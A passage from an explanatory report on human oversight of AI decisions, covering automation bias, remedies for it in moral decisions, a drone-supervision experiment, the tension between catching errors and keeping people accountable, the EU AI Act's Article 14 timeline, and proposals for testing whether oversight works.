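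Wilson and colleagues also did not report a significant change in how closely people followed the AI. The exercise may therefore have shifted people's own preferences without making them better at overruling a biased recommendation. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that psychologists still dispute how well such tests predict behaviour, and that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, not prejudice.

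### Do the remedies work on moral decisions?

Researchers have tried only some of these remedies on moral questions, and mostly measured how much advice changed people's answers, not whether people could tell good advice from bad. Participants in two of Landes and colleagues' studies, the military cadets, and the people in the drone-warfare simulation all answered before seeing the advice, and many still changed their answers. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether committing to an answer made people harder to sway.

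The evidence on explanations is mixed. Good reasons did not clearly make the British chatbot's advice more persuasive, but absurd ones stopped it from persuading people, so an explanation can at least expose a very bad moral argument. Meincke and colleagues directly tested hiding the source of moral advice, but only for its effect on preferences. Raees and Papangelis's list of common interventions does not include blind review, separate review of facts and values, or planted errors.

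Some remedies would be hard to transfer to moral decisions. Rewards and feedback need a right answer to judge reviewers against. Explanations help when checking a decision is easier than making it, but a surgeon checking whether survival should outweigh waiting time in allocating a liver has to do much the same thinking as if she were deciding herself.

Supervisors could still use planted errors if they chose verdicts that hardly anyone would defend. They could also test a reviewer's consistency by showing her the same case twice, weeks apart, with only an irrelevant detail changed.

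### One button or several

Limiting people's choices can also improve their decisions. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. On each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI left all six actions available to one group. For the other groups, it blocked supposedly unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one.

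People with only one permitted action made better and faster decisions than the other groups. Cutting the number of permitted actions from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants might have avoided those anyway.

The tenth flight ended in a crash whatever people did. Afterwards, people with only one permitted action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible.

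The gain in accuracy does not show that people reviewed better. For the first nine flights, the AI always left the right action available, so people who had one option just had to select it. Faas and colleagues did not test what happens when an AI blocks the right action, which is when an overseer would matter most.

Feeling responsible is an unreliable guide too. People with several options felt responsible even though nothing they chose could have prevented the last crash. An employer could therefore make staff feel responsible by giving them choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and suspect that the option to reject every action was one. Participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

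### Catching errors or answering for them

The drone experiment suggests that two purposes of oversight can conflict: catching errors and keeping someone answerable. If the aim is to catch errors, the final say should go to whoever makes fewer of them, which is the AI rather than its original reviewer in the example of 100 yes-or-no questions. But a person can be answerable for a decision only if they understand it and have real power to change it, even for the worse.

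Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify both purposes in a legal article that shares the title *Better Together?* with the child-protection experiment. They add a third purpose, bringing empathy into decisions. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for younger siblings can extend a deadline.

An organisation that doesn't say whether oversight is meant to improve accuracy or to keep a person accountable may achieve neither. Someone who can only press one button will take the blame for a crash they couldn't control. A bail judge with full discretion can answer for her decisions but may make worse ones than the algorithm. This conflict would ease if reviewers were better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, because a reviewer who overrides mostly wrong outputs can keep her authority with little loss of accuracy.

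### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of the AI Act's oversight rule for high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a form that lets overseers understand their abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though some uses in policing and border control may be exempt.

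The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment now in force has postponed it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing from July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to a Council of the EU statement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

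Awareness alone may achieve little. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could fail, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the law should require measures that make automation bias less likely. The organisation using the system controls many of the causes of this bias, such as workload and lack of training, but Article 14 places the awareness duty on the provider. A separate article requires the user organisation to appoint competent, trained overseers with enough authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

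The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion or any cognitive bias other than automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could lead people to reject too many good outputs. Lawmakers may have accepted that risk because they would rather tolerate some human error than let machines gradually take over decisions. But if a reviewer already distrusts an AI's moral judgement, a general warning to be sceptical could lead her to wrongly overrule it more often without prompting her to recheck the facts.

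A breach would also be hard to prove in court. One bad approval rarely shows automation bias, and people may disagree about whether the approval was bad. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer could still reasonably judge the process fair, since picking one more woman would have made the rates equal.

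### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, raises a more basic objection. After surveying 41 such policies, Green concludes that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool, offer reassurance that an official signs off on its outputs, and blame that official when the tool fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed oversight works, and submit both for public approval.

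The objection is still relevant in the United States. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for government AI.

Green's first claim is too sweeping, since child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. But that evidence comes from one workplace, and most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm, so whether people can oversee a system has to be established case by case.

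Walter therefore proposed compulsory tests for every high-risk use. The simplest tests would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened had nobody intervened. If oversight did not prevent harm, regulators should not count it as a safeguard. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, went further. It called for randomised trials and said that a system whose biases reviewers can't prevent should not go into use in its existing form. Without that restriction, a biased system could keep running after its ineffective reviewers were removed.

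Article 14 as adopted requires no such trial. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each arrangement a possible "gold standard" but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive. Even a well-funded trial could miss important errors. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 200 ordinary cases will contain only about ten errors, so testers would need to plant more. Testers also can't compare final outcomes without agreement on which are better, so on moral questions a trial could show only whether reviewers catch factual errors, indefensible verdicts and inconsistencies.

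A test also needs a definition of success. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement to outperform either alone. An overseer could be good at taking over, like a safety driver who grabs the wheel in time, and still be poor at spotting a wrong risk score.

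Their framework also divides the work among at least three groups. Some people check individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues present this as a design to develop further, not one that experiments have shown to work. It could help with the kind of moderate bias that got past reviewers in the hiring experiment. An analyst reviewing a year of shortlists could notice the bias and have the system changed, instead of relying on each recruiter to correct it.
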